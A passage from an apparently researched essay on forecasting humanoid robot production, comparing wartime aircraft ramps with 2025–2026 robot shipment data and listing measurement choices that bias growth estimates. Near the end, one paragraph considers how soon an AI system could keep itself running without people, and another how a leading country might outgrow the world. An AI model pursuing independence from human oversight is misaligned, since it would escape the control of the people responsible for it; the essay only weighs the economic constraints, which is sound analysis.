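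The commenter could fairly reply that humanoids start from a much smaller base. Aircraft made up about 0.55 percent of American output in 1940. Humanoid robots earned their makers about $440 million in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) reported by CGTN (2026). In a world economy of more than $100 trillion, that is less than a thousandth of aircraft's share. An industry that small could perhaps grow tenfold for a year or two without straining its suppliers, so the aircraft multipliers may be too low for the first years, though they are unlikely to be too low for all five. Two tenfold years would bring output to a million robots, and a third would require ten million. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, could support about 500,000 humanoids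 a year.

### Car factories by weight and by floor space

Todd bases his estimate of a billion robots on the capacity of car factories, not on a ramp rate. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms each. He assumes that converted factories could produce half that total weight in 80-kilogram robots, which gives about 840 million a year.

An estimate based on floor space is about a tenth of Todd's. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. The same car factories would then produce about 80 million humanoids.

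Converting car production to robot production by weight probably overstates how many robots could be made, because a kilogram of robot, with its many small joints and motors, takes more work than a kilogram of car. The floor-space figure is also shaky because it comes from one small American plant, Agility's RoboFab, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60 percent of that target. Neither measure covers the reducers, which car assembly plants don't make. A reader of Todd's post objected that the flow of parts through several tiers of suppliers usually limits a factory more than the building does, and thought scaling up would take 20 years.

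### What counts as robot growth

Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025 cover five kinds of robot. The doubling times describe the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Output, 2025 | Doubling time | Annual multiplier | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 | $0.4 billion |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 | $0.3 billion |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 | $18 billion |
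| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 | n/a |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 | n/a |

Each value is output multiplied by an approximate price. IDC's figures imply a price of about $24,000 for a humanoid. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of robot arms at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 each if that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024. The largest maker of quadrupeds (four-legged robots) is the Chinese company Unitree. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold 17,946 quadrupeds in the first three quarters of 2025 for 42 percent of its revenue, or roughly $4,000 each.

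The total number of robots across the five types grows by 24 percent a year and doubles in 38 months. But 99 percent of those robots are drones and wheeled robots, and most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms taken together double in 31 months by number. They take 52 months to double by value, because arms supply almost all the value. Averaging the five types' multipliers with equal weight gives a doubling time of 12 months.

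Denain and Rivière report an average doubling time of about three years, which appears to be the unweighted average of the five doubling times. It happens to match the doubling time of the total unit count. The slowest product most influences an average of doubling times, while the fastest most influences an average of multipliers.

Of these measures, value at 2025 prices best shows how much factory capacity goes into robots today, but its current growth rate could fail to reflect a coming acceleration. If both trends continued at constant prices, humanoids would overtake arms in value in about three years, and the combined growth rate would rise steeply. Arms may also be speeding up a little. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that factories installed more than 600,000 arms in 2025, up 11 percent. At that pace, installations would double in 80 months instead of 98.

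### Humanoids in 2026, by number and by value

Market research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total at more than 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's estimate of nearly 25,000, up 432 percent. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

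The three research firms differ less on growth rates than on counts. Comparing each firm's count with its own earlier one gives doubling times of 6.3, 6.0 and 5.0 months, all close to Denain and Rivière's six. But estimates for 2025 range from roughly 13,000, which *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) attributes to the research firm Omdia, to IDC's 18,000. A forecaster who took the 2025 base from one firm and the 2026 count from another could get a doubling time anywhere from four to eight months.

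Growth may have slowed since. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter. That is about 45 percent above the first half's quarterly average and implies a doubling time of eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, since orders may be seasonal.

A unit count overstates growth in output when the product shrinks during a ramp, as happened with German fighters in 1944 and more recently with Unitree's humanoid robots. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives a three-year total of 5,632, which leaves about 5,200 for 2025. Unit sales therefore rose about a thousandfold in two years, while revenue from humanoids rose only about 290-fold, from 3 million yuan to the 868 million reported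 in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The average price fell by almost three-quarters, partly because Unitree moved from a full-size model to a smaller one. Neither growth figure is useful for extrapolation, because both start from sales of only five robots.

Prices have not fallen everywhere. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, earned 1.05 billion yuan in all of 2025 and almost 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped about 5,200 humanoids in the first period and 9,700 in the second, so its revenue per robot hardly changed. (Comparing those revenues directly gives a multiplier of 1.9, but the second figure covers only six months, and the yearly rate of sales rose 3.8-fold.)

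Few of these robots do industrial work yet. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performances, research and collecting training data. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total, and most of those are in pilot projects. A forecast about robots replacing factory workers should start from a number closer to 4,000 than to 22,000.

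### From a wartime acceleration to 30 million humanoids

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become useful for a huge range of tasks and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, an annual multiplier of 2.52. The newest counts make that starting point reasonable. Output ran at about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months would take it to roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027.

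They then multiply 2.52 by the accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 from their historical cases, and let the new rate run for three years:

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

They round this to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The upper figure needs a multiplier of 5.5, which none of their historical ramps reached, even after the shock. In this scenario, humanoid production would already be growing almost as fast before the surge in demand as American fighter production did after demand for fighters surged.

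The table shows estimates from other treatments of the same cases. Every row starts from 200,000 robots a year except the last, which is Denain and Rivière's separate estimate based on factories and components.

| Method | Humanoids a year, end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Accelerated multipliers, three years | 9 to 34 million |
| Accelerated multipliers, two years | 2.5 to 6 million |
| Accelerated logarithmic growth rates (1.6 to 4.6 times), three years | 17 million to 69 billion |
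| Multipliers seen after the shocks (1.7 to 4.47), three years | 1 to 18 million |
| Factories and components | 5 to 10 million |

Scaling the growth rate gives an implausible result here, since 69 billion robots a year is about eight for every person alive. The multipliers that producers achieved give a range that contains the component-based range. Fighter production, which grew 14-fold from 1940 to 1943, would give 2.8 million robots a year.

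Most of the gap between the accelerated multipliers' 10 to 30 million and the component-based estimate's 5 to 10 million comes from one year of growth. For the component-based estimate, Denain and Rivière assume that manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. Applying the accelerated multipliers for only two years gives 2.5 to 6 million, slightly below the component-based range.

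The component-based estimate is the better of the two because it includes delays and shortages that a growth rate can hide. But it still depends partly on ramp rates, because it assumes that makers of reducers could expand 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock. Doing so in three years would require an annual multiplier of 2.2 to 3.1, about the same as wartime fighter production. Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids "clearly achievable" and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The count also depends on the design. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, so the supply that supports 5 to 10 million simple humanoids would support only about 2 to 3 million dexterous ones.

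Market forecasts without a demand shock are far lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts humanoid shipments above 510,000 in 2030, growing nearly 95 percent a year. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 even without a demand surge, because they assume it keeps doubling every nine months. If production reached 200,000 in 2027 but its growth before the shock was only IDC's 95 percent a year, the same accelerations would give 4 to 16 million. But IDC's path already looks too slow, since it implies about 35,000 humanoids for 2026 and Counterpoint had counted 38,000 by September.

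### Why past ramps may be too slow a guide

Some flaws in the record understate growth. A count of robots misses improvements in what each robot can do, just as a count of planes missed the shift from trainers to bombers. The omission could be larger for robots, because their makers can improve them after delivery. Wartime factories could not double the useful output of every plane already at the front. If a software update did that for every humanoid in use, the robot count would not change.

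Satisfied demand also lowers measured growth, as it did for American aircraft in 1944. Todd expects demand for capable robots to reach about a billion a year, so producers could grow for a long time before they ran out of customers. Current demand, however, is unclear. *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, a Reuters report in The Standard, notes that humanoid technology has not yet proved commercially viable and that Chinese regulators are asking whether sales to state-backed projects reflect real demand. Output could rise faster than it has so far if robots suddenly became useful, or stall with factories half empty if they stay a novelty.

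Human managers ran every ramp in the record, and Denain and Rivière assume they would run this one. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could scale up production two to ten times faster than anyone has before. At that speed, reaching a billion robots a year would take between 20 months and 8 years, instead of the 17 years he gets from annual doubling. The commenter on his post guessed about one year. The commenter argued that AI would need less experience on the job because it could study the records of many companies at once, and that ordinary companies must be well short of the physical limit because SpaceX already seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin.

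The SpaceX comparison selects on the outcome, since people cite SpaceX because it succeeded. It supports the narrower point that typical companies are slower than they have to be. But a tenfold speed-up would have to apply to construction as well as management. A Chinese humanoid robot factory that now takes six to nine months to build would have to go up in about three weeks, and so would the factories that supply it. A twofold speed-up is much easier to believe, though nobody has measured either.

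### The choices compared

The table shows how each measurement choice changes the apparent speed of growth, and includes the size of the effect where the cases in earlier sections provide one. All times are doubling times.

| Choice | Makes growth look | Size | When the bias disappears or reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product stands for the whole economy | Faster | US aircraft 12 months, US GDP 58 | The product is a mature one, such as robotic arms |
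| Starting from a small base | Faster | US aircraft 7.4 months in 1941, 14 in 1943 | The new industry starts smaller still |
| Starting in a slump | Faster | German arms 19 months, or 24 if the base was 20% too low | The starting date is a peak |
| Extending the fastest year | Faster | War Department deliveries 6 months in 1942, 15 in 1943 | A second shock speeds growth up again |
| Choosing famous ramps | Faster | US fighters 1 to 3 months faster than all War Department deliveries | The claim is only about what is possible |
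| Counting conversion as growth | Faster | Over a third of the rise in US military output, 1941–43 | The claim is only about the new product |
| Gross output, not value added | Faster | Invented tank plant 8 months, not 15 | Manufacturers bring work back in-house |
| Early-year prices | Faster | Soviet GNP 6.2 years, or 12.9 at late-year costs | The fast-growing goods become dearer |
| Multiplying an already fast rate by a past acceleration | Faster | 9–34 million humanoids, not 1–18 million | The product was barely growing before |
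| Counting units, not size | Slower | US aircraft 12 months by number, 8.8 by weight | Products shrink: German planes 18 months by number, 40 by weight |
| Treating new models as equal to old ones | Slower | Soviet machinery 31 months, or 26 with finer adjustment | New models are simpler or do less |
| Including years when buyers had enough | Slower | US aircraft 12 months with 1944, 9.4 without | Supply was the limit |
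| Assuming human managers | Slower | Unknown; Todd guesses 2 to 10 times | Parts, power or construction set the pace |

A forecaster can't correct an estimate by multiplying all these sizes together, because some rows overlap. For example, the fastest year of a ramp is often the one with the smallest base. The rows also come from different countries and industries, so a correction that fits American aircraft may not fit Chinese robots.

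Of the choices whose effects have been measured, the one in the first row has the largest effect, nearly a factor of five. Most of the others change a doubling time by a factor of two or less. A forecaster who uses aircraft production to predict economic growth therefore can't fix the estimate with better aircraft data. That choice is not an error, though, if the goal is to estimate how many aircraft a country could build.

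### When one product is the right measure

Military power can depend on a few products that make up a tiny part of the economy. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, after a demand shock, without hitting especially hard limits. If a military drone cost $500, 100 million of them would cost $50 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of US GDP. A country could therefore acquire an enormous drone force without any unusual change in its GDP.

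The Soviet Union in 1942 is a strong case for looking at weapons production alone. An analyst who looked only at its shrinking GDP would have expected a collapse, but its military output had more than doubled. The country needed to convert its industry to weapons, even though this made tank production a bad guide to the economy as a whole.

Robots might matter even more than weapons, because they can make other things. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* argues that general-purpose robots would separate capital from labour, so a country's production capacity would depend heavily on how many robots it could make. If so, robot output would show growth before national accounts did.

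A ramp rate is a poor measure of military power, even for a single weapon. German combat aircraft output grew about as fast as American output between 1942 and 1944, but the United States started from a much higher level and won the air war. A side's strength in a drone war depends on how many working drones it has, how fast it loses them and how long it can keep replacing them. A short war may depend on existing drones and factories. In a long war, replacing drones requires chips, explosives, electricity and trained people, and the size of each side's economy matters more each year.

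### When only the whole economy will do

Some claims about AI takeoff concern total output. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose a country has a quarter of world output and everyone else grows by 3 percent a year. If its economy doubled as fast as American military aircraft output did in the Second World War, it would overtake the others combined in about 20 months. At the growth rate of American GDP from 1940 to 1944, it would take almost ten years. Counting robots or drones can't show which rate is more realistic, because the country would also have to expand its mines, farms and power stations. The one-year doublings in Binder's models, whether or not they are accurate, are estimates for total output.

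The same episode considers whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. An economy growing about 2.3 percent a year takes 30 years to double. But 30 years of ordinary growth also brings new inventions, while an economy that doubles by copying its present factories has only twice as much of today's equipment. Even GDP is therefore only a partial measure of technological advantage, and the quality of the technology needs separate evidence.

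Whether AI could keep itself running without people also depends on the whole economy. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to build enough of them and win regulators' approval. An AI system that depended on no one would need robots, along with the chip factories, power stations and repair shops that keep them working. It could not become independent until the slowest of these was ready.

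A single product's ramp rate is a fair guide to robot production only while robots take a small share of world output, and claims about robots replacing human labour extend past that point. Ten million humanoids at the 2025 average price would cost about $240 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of world output. Manufacturers could plausibly build that many by converting plants and outbidding other buyers for parts. A billion humanoids a year, at the $10,000 each that Todd expects after a thousandfold rise in production, would cost $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output. Manufacturers could no longer get enough steel, motors and electricity by diverting a little from other buyers, so robot production could grow only about as fast as the industries that supply it.
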